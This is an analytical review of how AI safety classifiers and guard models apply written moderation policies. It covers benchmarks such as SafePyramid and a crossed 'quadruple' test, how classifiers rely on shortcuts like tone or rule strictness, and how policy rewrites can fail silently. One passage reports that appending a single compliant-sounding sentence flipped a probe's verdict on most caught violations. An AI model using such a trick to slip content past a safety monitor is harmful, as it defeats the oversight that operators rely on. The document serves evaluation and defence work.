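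| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Word-frequency AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Written verdicts | 0.982 |
| AIReg-Bench | Human experts | 0.957 |
| SafePyramid | Rules paired with conversations | above 0.90 |
| OmniCompliance | Enforcement reports | 0.896 |
| CompliBench | Written verdicts and metadata | 0.879 |
| FlexBench | Moderation labels | 0.802 |
| IFEval | A program that checks each answer | 0.574 |

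The auditors judged that the first four cannot show whether a detector uses the rule, and that CompliBench is borderline. AIReg-Bench has expert labels, but the baseline still scored 0.957 on it from the compliance documents alone. This is probably because each document was written to be either compliant or noncompliant, and the two kinds differ in style. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as formatting requirements, and the words in its texts give little indication of the label.

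Tone has a similar effect on OmniCompliance. The auditors took a direction in the model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews and used it to classify the compliance cases. Its average AUROC was 0.914, higher than the word-frequency baseline's, although no regulations were used to derive it. Their own probe was also sensitive to tone. Adding one sentence in a compliant style to the end of a text reversed the probe's verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught.

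SafePyramid has the opposite problem. The baseline scored above 0.90 from the rule text alone and exactly 0.500 from the conversation alone. Conversations in the benchmark evidently break some rules far more often than others, so a classifier can guess the answer from the rule. Its verdicts on this benchmark could therefore depend heavily on the rule even if it never applied the rule to the conversation.

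A high baseline doesn't prove that a particular guard took the shortcut. On DynaBench, the baseline scored 0.982 when trained on other items in the test set, but its F1 was only 0.51 to 0.61 when trained on the official training set. A guard trained on the official set couldn't have learned from it the word patterns that the baseline found in the test set. LPG's 0.913 without a policy must have another explanation, such as a general ability to recognise conversations that look like violations.

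### Replacing a prohibition with a permission

A test can rule out these shortcuts by showing the classifier the same content under two policies, one that prohibits it and one that allows it. The classifier then can't infer the right verdict from the content alone.

The paired score that Song and colleagues use for images gives credit for a pair only when the classifier gets both verdicts right. A classifier that ignores the policy scores zero because it must get one verdict in each pair wrong. Tossing a coin for each prompt would score 25 on average.

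| Model | Type | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | Guard | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Guard with written reasoning | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 70.6 | 50.6 |

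All three guards scored below chance, which means they usually gave the same verdict under both policies. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B did equally badly and its 72-billion-parameter version did much better, so safety training isn't the only possible cause. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest paired score of these models but failed on about half the pairs. People judged 88% to 90% of the individual prompts correctly, so the task isn't unreasonably hard, though Song and colleagues don't give a paired score for people.

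General models look much more responsive to the rule in a test by Weng and colleagues, who gave five judge models 200 records each of AI agents at work. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", and the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, the lowest share among the five, and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, the highest. The more capable GPT-5.6-sol changed 59%. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe.

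This is good evidence that the judges' verdicts depend on the policy, but weaker evidence that they applied it correctly. Weng and colleagues chose half of their main sample from records that human annotators had labelled unsafe by a strict standard and safe by a lenient one, or otherwise disagreed about. If the 200 records had the same mix, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141, although the human standards may not match the two policies exactly. A judge that simply became more lenient about everything would also have changed its verdicts in the right direction.

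*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* describes the same weakness in one of its own tests. The auditors paired each of 208 real scenarios with a permissive rule and a prohibitive rule of similar length. Their original probe had an AUROC of 0.502 on these pairs, and Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard did no better. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model acting as a judge, ordered 86.5% of the pairs correctly. But the correct label was always "compliant" under the permissive rule and "violation" under the prohibitive one, so a judge could succeed by recognising which rule sounds stricter, without reading the scenario.

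Small classifiers that the auditors trained on the pairs, using the same kind of activations, reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.94, depending on the model. They may have learned to compare the rule with the scenario, or only to tell permission from prohibition.

Other judges did surprisingly badly. Without examples, GPT-4o was right on 46.2% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 26.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.9%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama may have relied more on the tone of the rule, which happened to give the correct answer every time. So the auditors are right not to conclude that the other models ignore the rule more than Llama does.

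### Citing a clause and deciding by it

A fairer replacement would have the same words and overall strictness as the original rule but reverse the verdict on the case at hand. The auditors tested LPG with rules like this:

- **Original:** a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant retail account below \$1,000 and a dormant institutional account below \$5,000.
- **Replacement:** a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant retail account below \$5,000 and a dormant institutional account below \$1,000.

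A bank that applies simplified checks to a dormant retail account holding \$2,500 breaks the original rule but complies with the replacement. The auditors gave LPG 200 violating cases, each with the rule it broke and four irrelevant rules from other domains. LPG flagged 182 of them. The auditors then edited the list of rules and counted how many of those 182 verdicts changed from unsafe to safe. This count avoids the ambiguity in Li and colleagues' rates.

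| Edit to the list of rules | Should the verdict change? | Changed to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | Yes | 44.5% |
| Replace it with the version that allows the case | Yes | 7.1% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | No | 2.7% |

LPG kept 169 of its 182 unsafe verdicts after the rule changed to allow the case. General confusion about the list of rules doesn't explain this result, because adding irrelevant rules had little effect and 92.5% of verdicts stayed the same when the auditors shuffled the rules.

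LPG's output includes the number of the rule it flags as violated. When the violated rule was in the list, LPG gave the right number 91% to 95% of the time. Li and colleagues present these citations as a way for operators to check each decision against a clause, but *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found that a correct citation was weak evidence that the decision followed from the clause. The other four rules came from different domains, so LPG could find the right number by looking for the rule about bank accounts, without using the limits in that rule.

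A log full of correct clause numbers could therefore mislead the forum. If a guard flags an aimbot link and cites the clause on cheating software, the forum knows only that the guard matched the post to the right subject. A guard that flagged every post about cheating software, including those the clause allows, would produce the same log entry.

The 7.1% figure probably overstates how often LPG would ignore an ordinary edit. The original and replacement rules use the same words and numbers in a different order, whereas an operator's rewrite usually changes the words. The forum's change from "must not discuss" to "must not link to" would be easier to detect. LPG also did better when the rule was removed, though it still kept more than half of its flags.

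### Crossing two rules with two cases

The bank example becomes a stronger test with the addition of a second case, in which a dormant institutional account also holds \$2,500. The two rules and two cases give four combinations, which the auditors call a quadruple:

| | Retail account, \$2,500 | Institutional account, \$2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: \$1,000 retail, \$5,000 institutional | Violation | Compliant |
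| Limits: \$5,000 retail, \$1,000 institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule appears once with a case that violates it and once with a case that complies, and each case appears with one rule it violates and one it complies with. Neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the verdict, so a classifier has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type in the rule and compare that limit with \$2,500.

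Even a classifier that reads both parts will fail if it just adds up how bad each one looks. Suppose it gives the rules scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, gives the cases scores $c_1$ and $c_2$, and flags any total above a threshold $t$. To get all four verdicts right, it needs

$$r_1+c_1>t,\quad r_2+c_2>t,\quad r_1+c_2\leq t,\quad r_2+c_1\leq t$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $r_1+r_2+c_1+c_2>2t$, but adding the last two gives $r_1+r_2+c_1+c_2\leq 2t$, so no such scores exist. This also rules out a classifier that checks for a strict rule and a suspicious case.

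The design needs the account types because two retention limits and two retention periods wouldn't be enough. If the limits were 90 and 180 days, any period that broke the 180-day limit would also break the 90-day one. The shorter limit would always be stricter and the longer period always worse, so a classifier could do well by adding a score for the limit's strictness to a score for the period's length.

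The full benchmark has 200 quadruples from eight domains, for a total of 800 combinations. A program works out each label by comparing numbers, so no person or model had to judge the cases. The auditors inspected 45 quadruples by hand and found no design flaws. Four had small grammatical errors, which the auditors corrected.

The results below include the share of quadruples in which a detector got all four verdicts right. Random guessing would achieve that 6.25% of the time.

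| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the quadruples | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0–0.5% |
| LPG | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, one-word answer | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

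A detector that ignores the rule gives a case the same verdict under both versions, so it gets exactly two of the four combinations right, never all four. It therefore scores zero, which is worse than guessing. LPG scored 1.0%, as expected if the exact limits almost never affected its verdicts. Its AUROC was 0.943 on OmniCompliance, where the answer can be inferred from the scenario alone.

Training a probe directly on the quadruples helped a little. The best probe used the activations of Qwen3-8B and scored 11.0%, which is above chance but far from useful. These activations may contain some information about how the rule applies to the case, but a small classifier couldn't recover much of it.

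### What written reasoning changes

The last two rows compare the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same rules and cases. It got about three quarters of the quadruples entirely right when it could reason first, but none when it had to answer immediately. The result with reasoning also shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can work out the answers, so a broken benchmark doesn't explain the other detectors' failures.

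The reasoning result comes from a small test with one prompt and one random seed. The auditors selected 40 quadruples but probably had to leave one out, because the reported 74.4% and its 95% interval of 58.9% to 85.4% match 29 out of 39, and no whole number out of 40 gives 74.4%. Even with so few quadruples, the gap is too large to be sampling error.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Reasoning gave the model both far more computation and a place to write down intermediate steps, and the auditors didn't give the one-word judge comparable computation in another form. LPG does some of its reasoning in ten unwritten internal steps, which weren't enough here.

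The questions also suit written reasoning unusually well, because they all require finding a limit and comparing two numbers. A detector could fail at this and still follow a rule that depends on whether a post contains a link. For example, the 8-billion-parameter judge failed completely on the quadruples when it had to answer in one word, but it responded to the difference between permissive and prohibitive rules in most of the 208 pairs, so rules did affect its verdicts.

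*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* concludes that rule blindness affects every fast detector it tested, including policy-configurable guards. However, LPG was the only policy-configurable guard in the crossed test. The audit didn't include DynaGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning, and it didn't run any large general model on the quadruples. The best general models may well pass, but the benchmark can't confirm that.

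Written reasoning also improved results in other tests with rules that aren't numeric. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B followed 82% of clause removals with written reasoning, compared with 64% without it. In Song and colleagues' paired image test, written reasoning raised the score of the small general model Qwen3.5-4B from 4.4 to 17.8 and that of the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6 to 29.8. These gains are smaller than the one on the quadruples, and both image scores are still low.

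Written reasoning also makes classification much slower. It increased Qwen3-4B's average time per conversation from 0.2 to 7 seconds on the modified DynaBench, and the larger Qwen3.5 model's time per image from 0.1 to 13 seconds. A forum that screens every post before publication might find either delay too long. It could use the slower method only on posts that a fast classifier flags, but this would only correct wrong flags. If the new policy prohibits something that the old one allowed, a fast classifier that ignores the new policy would not flag those posts, so the slower model would never check them.

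A guard model that writes out its reasoning does not necessarily respond to the policy. GuardReasoner-VL-3B writes out its reasoning and took about two seconds per image, roughly twice as long as GPT-5.4, but it rarely got both sides of a pair right.

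## Can classifiers apply long policies with exceptions and new terms?

Language models apply self-contained rules fairly well, but they make many more mistakes when rules modify each other or depend on terms that only the policy defines. Smaller guard models can often apply an exception correctly when it is next to the rule it modifies, but not when they have to find it in a long policy, and new terms cause mistakes in both cases.

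### From one rule to a policy

A label such as "cheating software" asks one question about a post. A policy can add exceptions, which waive a rule in some circumstances, and conditions, which impose extra requirements in others. It may also say which clause wins when two conflict, and define words differently from everyday use. Suppose the gaming forum expands its ban on links:

- **Definition:** Cheating software is any program that automates a player's aiming, movement or reloading.
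- **Rule 1:** Posts must not link to cheating software.
- **Rule 2 (exception):** Rule 1 does not apply on the anti-cheat developers' board.
- **Rule 3 (condition):** If the software works with the current version of the game, a post on that board must hide the link from everyone but staff. Otherwise it breaks rule 1, whatever rule 2 says.

Someone on the anti-cheat board then posts "New reload macro, download here. Still works after Tuesday's patch", with a link that everyone can see. The verdict depends on how much of the policy the classifier applies:

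| Clauses applied | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 alone | Unclear, since some players don't consider macros cheating |
| Rule 1 and the definition | Violation |
| The same, plus rule 2 | Allowed |
| The same, plus rule 3 | Violation |

Let $L$ mean that the post links to software covered by the definition, $B$ that it is on the anti-cheat board, $W$ that the software works with the current version, and $H$ that the link is hidden. The post is a violation if

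$$V = L \land (\lnot B \lor (W \land \lnot H))$$

A classifier that ignored rules 2 and 3 would label this post correctly by luck, but would mislabel it if the author had hidden the link.

### What SafePyramid tests

Zhang and colleagues built SafePyramid to test how well models apply such policies. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, averaging about 13 turns, in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies, for a total of 3,000:

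| Policy | Average number of rules | Average number violated |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| The same rules plus exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 |
| Rules built on an invented legal framework | 33.0 | 6.8 |

The model has to list every rule the conversation violates. Unless stated otherwise, the results below use the strictest score, which gives credit only if the list is exactly right.

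In one conversation, the founder of a start-up asks how to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time. Under the 17 independent rules, the chatbot's answers violate rules 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 17. Adding six exceptions and seven conditions changes the correct list of violations to rules 4, 7, 8, 9, 13, 18 and 20. The chatbot complied with the original rule 7, which requires it to recommend professional advice whenever it provides code. But one of the new conditions also requires it to warn about legal penalties if the user mentions a tight deadline. It gave no such warning, so it now violates rule 7.

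The third policy for this conversation prohibits "Deployment-Ready Material" during "Contested Standing" unless the chatbot has completed a "Containment Verification". A model applying this rule has to look up three definitions and check them against ten turns of conversation.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model listed exactly the right rules:

| Model | Method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
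|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

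These scores leave out cases that a model refused to judge. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of all cases. Counting those refusals as errors would lower its average across the three policies from 34.9% to about 32%.

Scores would fall from left to right even if exceptions and new terms added no difficulty, because a longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ rules right with probability $q^n$. GPT-5.5's 54.0% on 16.1 rules implies a $q$ of about 96.2%. The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gives 94.3%. Keeping $q$ fixed and changing only the number of rules gives these predictions:

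| Whole-policy score | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, predicted | 33% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, actual | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, predicted | 18% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, actual | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The longer list is enough to explain GPT-5.5's first drop but not its second, and it explains neither of the guard's drops. This doesn't prove that exceptions are easy for GPT-5.5, because many of the added clauses don't apply to the conversation and may be easy to dismiss.

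The second drop isn't purely due to new vocabulary either. Zhang and colleagues describe the invented framework as a way to isolate the difficulty of new vocabulary, but their checklist for these policies also requires different triggers and logic from the earlier rules. The policies also contain about ten conditions each instead of seven.

### Judging one rule at a time

In the one-rule-at-a-time test, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a single rule and the relevant parts of the policy, asked whether the conversation violated that rule, and combined the answers into a list. When the policy had exceptions and conditions, this raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score from 2.0% to 42.3%, above GPT-5.5's score with the whole policy. The guard can evidently apply most exceptions when it is shown them. Its main difficulty is finding the relevant clauses among about 29 and combining the results.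 Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the guard reasons about each rule separately.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reading the full policy is much less of a problem for GPT-5.5, because its average score on a more lenient measure rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%. However, that average combines two opposite changes. GPT-5.5's exact-match score rose 16 points with exceptions and conditions and fell six points with independent rules. So finding the relevant clauses is also a substantial problem for GPT-5.5.

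Neither model does well with the invented framework even when someone has gathered the relevant text, so organising the policy better is unlikely to be enough when an operator introduces unfamiliar concepts.

Splitting up rules can also reduce false alarms. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) tested 16 regulations on images unrelated to them. Judging each regulation as a whole falsely flagged 12.1% of the images overall, and 52.8% for the regulation on dangerous organisations and individuals. Breaking the regulations into small, neutrally worded checks lowered the overall rate to 2.0%.

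The forum would have to make sure that every question about rule 1 also included the definition and rules 2 and 3. A program could do this if each exception named the rule it modifies, as SafePyramid's do. The model would still have to run once per rule, or about 29 times per conversation for SafePyramid's policies with exceptions. As a compromise, *Jev-Guard* arranges the policy as a tree. The model first chooses the branch that fits the case and then reads only the rules on that branch. This saves computation, but the model will not read the relevant rule if it chooses the wrong branch.

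### Where the errors come from

With independent rules, most errors involved rules on which the conversation contained direct evidence, not the distractors that Zhang and colleagues added on related topics. In one case, the policy said the chatbot must not suggest that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot had said that "some might argue" an AI deserves credit for this, but that most guidelines don't allow it. GPT-5.5 flagged the rule anyway. In 54% of the GPT-5.5 errors that Zhang and colleagues sampled for this type of rule, the model reacted to matching words without checking who held the view or whether the rule's conditions applied. GLiGuard made the same kind of mistake.

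Once the policy included exceptions, they became the main source of errors for most models. The most common failure in the GPT-5.5 sample (43%) was applying an exception whose conditions weren't met. For example, one exception applied only if the user asked exclusively about the ethics of a moderation decision, but GPT-5.5 applied it to a user who asked about the ethics and also asked for practical criteria. On the forum, a classifier would make the same error if it applied rule 2 to a post on the general board that only mentioned the anti-cheat board.

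With the invented framework, GPT-5.5 often reported a condition as a violated rule instead of reporting the rule that condition modifies. On the forum, this would mean reporting rule 3 instead of rule 1. The rate of these false reports rose from 2% per case to 26%.

Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most on the harder policies. They used the lenient measure, which averages exact matching with three looser versions. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting tested, the score hardly changed with independent rules, but it rose by 5.5 points with exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points with the invented framework. An operator who lowers the reasoning setting to save money would lose the most accuracy on the most complicated policies.

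Running models inside coding agents, which can work in steps and check intermediate results, also helped. On a sample of 300 cases per policy type, Claude Opus 4.7's exact-match rate on policies with exceptions and conditions rose from 33.3% to 41.1% when it ran inside Claude Code. On policies with the invented framework, the rate rose only from 19.4% to 20.4%, which could easily be chance.

All these scores are for models available by mid-2026. Companies have released stronger models since then, which may do considerably better.

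### OpenAI's test with several policies

OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once is similarly strict, because every label has to match. OpenAI also tested the models on two public datasets that ask for a simpler verdict:

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
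| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Training on policies improved the larger model by almost 14 points on the strict score but by less than three on the public datasets. The strict score requires every label to be right, so small differences in accuracy per label can produce a much larger gap. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per item, but if it were ten and errors were independent, the trained model would be right on 92.6% of individual labels and its base model on 89.4%.

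OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, but doesn't say by how much. Collecting those labels may be worthwhile for a policy that rarely changes.

The other limitation is computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews.

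Long policies may be a particular problem for gpt-oss-safeguard. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of online notes on using the model, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though it says the model can give reasonable output with about 10,000. SafePyramid's exceptions and conditions alone add about 1,200 tokens on average. The recommendation is consistent with the model's poor results on SafePyramid, but it is weak evidence because its only stated basis is "early testing".

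### Is exact matching too strict?

When content breaks many rules, exact matching is too strict for an operator who only needs to allow or block it, because finding six of seven violations may be as useful as finding all seven. One of SafePyramid's looser scores permits one missed rule and one wrongly added rule if a conversation violates five to nine rules. GPT-5.5 scores 84.8% on this measure with independent rules, 74.6% with exceptions and conditions, and 44.5% with the invented framework.

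SafePyramid can't show how often GPT-5.5 would correctly allow or block a conversation. The average conversation violates more than five rules, so a model that blocked everything would probably be right nearly every time.

For harmless posts, however, which make up most of what a forum receives, exact matching is no stricter than the operator's own standard. The correct list of rules is empty, so a single wrongly added rule blocks the post. As with Shieldstral's ten labels, small error rates add up. If 33 rules each had an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, together they would block 28% of harmless posts.

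*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both kinds of content. The researchers tested models on 1,000 records, mostly of AI agents at work, under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Half of the records complied with the policy. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's reported precision, recall and exact-match scores.

| Model | Allow-or-block accuracy | Exact set, all records | Compliant records flagged | Exact set, violating records |
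|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 52.7% | 42% | 47% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 77.1% | 3% | 57% |

GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violating records but named exactly the right rules in only half of those it caught. That wouldn't matter to an operator who only blocks content, but its false alarms on 42% of compliant records would. AdaGuard-8B was much better at naming the right rules and avoiding false alarms, but it had trained on data built in the same way as the test data. Its accuracy on policies with 51 to 100 rules was 88.4%, about the same as its overall accuracy, so length alone doesn't much reduce the accuracy of a guard trained on long policies.

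Which rule the classifier applies also matters if penalties differ, users can appeal, or the operator edits the policy. If a classifier correctly blocks a post but under the wrong clause, it may keep blocking that post after the forum repeals the clause the post actually broke.

### Policies and labels written by models

Language models wrote SafePyramid's conversations and policies. For each policy, the three models that hadn't written it then voted on which rules the conversation violated. Experts reviewed a random sample, agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, and removed the cases they disputed. Similar errors presumably remain in the cases they didn't review. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the 90% refers to rules or whole cases, which matters for exact matching. If 2% of individual labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, 44% of the policies with exceptions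 and conditions would contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect classifier would score 56% on them.

A careful reader could dispute one label in the voice-recording conversation. The founder says the boss is pushing for the project and believes a research exemption covers it. The policy requires the chatbot to warn that such claims need independent legal verification before implementation. The chatbot replied that "Authority claims like that need verification" and recommended consulting a professional. The benchmark labels this reply a violation, presumably because the warning wasn't explicit enough. A model that accepted the reply as compliant would get no credit for the whole case.

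GPT-5.4's results also raise questions about the labels. It was one of the three voters on the labels for two sets of policies, but when it later read the whole policies, it matched the final labels exactly in only 32.8% of the sampled cases for policies with exceptions and 15.7% for those with the invented framework. The voters had the easier task of working through a checklist for each rule, so their labels could still be much more reliable than GPT-5.4's later answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people on the same task, so the scores don't show how far models fall short of a trained moderator.

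Some of the policies are also strange. In the same example, one rule prohibits the chatbot from explaining how to collect sensitive voice data without asking users. But if the recordings involve children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk, an exception requires it to give the instructions, along with a method for obtaining parental consent. A privacy team would be unlikely to relax a rule because children were involved. Models may find such exceptions harder to follow than sensible ones. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark that tested more than 20 models, found that they struggled when new rules contradicted judgements they had learned in training. SafePyramid may therefore underestimate how well models would apply an ordinary company's exceptions.

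On the other hand, its rules are unusually explicit. The checklist bans vague words such as "reasonable" and "excessive", and each exception names the rule it overrides. Policies written by people often use vague words and don't specify which rule an exception overrides, and models make mistakes on those policies too. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two fast decision models, Jev and Laya, on rules from online communities and on 41 Facebook policies about hate speech. Jev was better at choosing the exact policy that a post violated, but neither model was close to perfect.

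## How can a policy rewrite fail without anyone noticing?

A policy rewrite usually changes the correct verdict on only a small share of posts, so a classifier can fail to apply the change at all and still look accurate. It may keep its old verdicts, respond to a narrow exception by flagging less of everything, produce scores that no longer fit the threshold, or never receive the new text. There is no public record of a deployed classifier failing this way, but few operators would be able to notice.

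### Accuracy hides the changed cases

A failure to apply the new policy is silent if it produces no error message and doesn't show in the usual metrics. Suppose the gaming forum checks 10,000 posts. Its old ban on discussing cheating software covers 500 of them, and its new ban on links covers only 300 of those, so the correct verdict changes for the other 200. A classifier that still applies the old policy perfectly gets those 200 wrong, but it agrees with the new policy on the remaining 9,800 posts, or 98%.

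If changed cases make up a share $c$ of all posts, and the classifier's accuracy is $a_c$ on those and $a_u$ on the unchanged ones, its overall accuracy is

$$A=(1-c)\,a_u+c\,a_c$$

With $c=0.02$, getting every changed case right instead of wrong adds only two points. Ordinary mistakes on other posts can easily outweigh that:

| Classifier | Changed cases right | Accuracy, new labels | Accuracy, old labels |
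|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rewrite, otherwise perfect | 0 of 200 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Follows the rewrite, otherwise perfect | 200 of 200 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Follows the rewrite, wrong on 3% of other posts | 200 of 200 | 97.1% | 95.1% |

A forum is most likely to see the results in the last column, because on the day it rewrites its policy, it only has posts labelled under the old one. On those labels, the classifier that ignores the rewrite scores higher than the one that follows it perfectly.

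Labels under the new policy would help reveal the failure, but not with every metric. The classifier that ignores the rewrite gets 300 of its 500 flags right and has an F1 of 0.75, which should worry the forum, but its AUROC can still be 0.99. A moderator who reads 100 random posts will find two changed cases on average and has a 13% chance of finding none.

Complaints are a better sign of a failed rewrite when the policy becomes looser, because users can cite the new rule and appeal when the forum wrongly removes their posts. When the policy becomes stricter, the errors are posts that stay up, and their authors have no reason to complain. Other users may report these posts, but a single reported post looks like an ordinary missed violation.

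*Case as Judge* (2026) notes that rewording alone can change decisions. An operator who sees changed verdicts could therefore wrongly conclude that the new policy has taken effect.

### Old verdicts persist

A general model has defaults for what to remove before anyone gives it a policy. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, measured how often a written policy overrides those defaults. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts from a hate speech dataset. Each model first decided whether to remove or allow each item without any criteria, then judged the items again under a looser policy and under a stricter one.

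The override success rate is the share of conflicting items on which the policy changes the model's verdict. If $D$ is the set of conflicting items, then

$$\text{OSR}=\frac{|\{x\in D:\text{the policy changes the verdict on }x\}|}{|D|}$$

For the looser policy, $D$ contains everything the model had removed. For the stricter policy, it contains everything the model had allowed.

| Model and content | OSR, looser policy | OSR, stricter policy |
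|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical claims | 69.4% | 10.2% |
| Mistral, medical claims | 80.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama, hate speech | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Mistral, hate speech | 73.4% | 58.1% |

In all four rows, the looser policy changed a larger share of verdicts than the stricter one. The difference was greatest for Llama on medical claims, where the stricter policy changed only about one verdict in ten.

But this 10.2% exaggerates the failure, because not every item in $D$ conflicts with the policy. The stricter medical policy bans contested and poorly supported claims but still allows true ones. Llama had allowed 343 claims, and the rates for each type of claim imply that about 210 of them were true, so it was right to keep those up. Llama removed only about 17% of the remaining 130 or so, which the stricter policy bans.

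Llama was also fairly confident in the verdicts it didn't change under the stricter medical policy, giving them an average probability of 83%. Operators sometimes send uncertain cases to human reviewers, but that would miss many of these errors. Mistral's average was only 41%, though, when it kept removing medical claims under the looser policy.

Fine-tuning did not reliably fix this. Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned both models on examples labelled under the new policies, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In six of the eight combinations of model, content and policy, the override success rate was lower than when the policy was given in the prompt. One of the two exceptions was Llama on the stricter medical policy, where the rate rose from 10.2% to 45.2%.

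However, a lower rate isn't always a worse result. For Llama on the stricter hate speech policy, it fell from 48.0% to 21.3%, which Barreto and colleagues describe as a substantial worsening. The counts below, worked out from their rates for each type of post, show that most of this fall was an improvement:

| Llama, stricter hate speech policy | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly removed, of 99 | 37 | 5 |
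| Hateful or offensive posts rightly removed, of 28 | 24 | 22 |
| Correct verdicts, of 127 | 86 | 116 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to leave harmless posts alone, as the training labels required, but each time it did so counted as a failure in the override success rate. The study doesn't report fine-tuned results by type of content for most of the other combinations, so it's unclear how often fine-tuning actually made the model worse. In three of the four medical combinations, the researchers also ran out of suitable examples and trained on just over 500 instead of 1,500. For the looser policy, most of those examples were labeled "remove".

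Both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may follow such policies much more closely. The study also compares a policy with no policy, rather than an old policy with a new one. The appendix gives one no-policy prompt for both subjects, and it asks about a "health claim". If the researchers used that prompt for the hate speech posts, the models' starting verdicts on those posts may be a poor baseline.

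The results still suggest that a rewrite is most likely to fail when it bans something the model would otherwise classify as harmless. If the forum bans talking about macros, for example, the model may keep allowing it. Few users would complain, because their posts would stay up.

### A narrow exception becomes general leniency

Many of the verdicts that Llama changed under the looser medical policy were wrong, although its 69.4% rate looks much better. The policy allowed contested and unproven claims but still banned claims that contradict the scientific consensus. Llama now allowed 109 of the 157 claims it had originally removed. The rates for each type of claim imply that about 53 of those 109 were false claims, which the dataset's labels still mark for removal.

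Llama allowed about 80% of the claims it should have restored under the looser policy and 61% of those it should have kept removing. It distinguished somewhat between the two groups, but mostly it became more lenient. The override success rate counts both kinds of change as a success.

Chance and Chang found a similar effect when they added an exception to a guard model's policy. They studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or affection. They used 100 posts for each of three slurs, and at least five people from the relevant community annotated each post. About 59% of the posts use the slur in a reclaimed sense, and the rest are derogatory.

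ShieldGemma's hate speech policy lists racial slurs as prohibited. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 for identifying reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system in the study. An operator who looked only at F1 would conclude that ShieldGemma had learned the exception.

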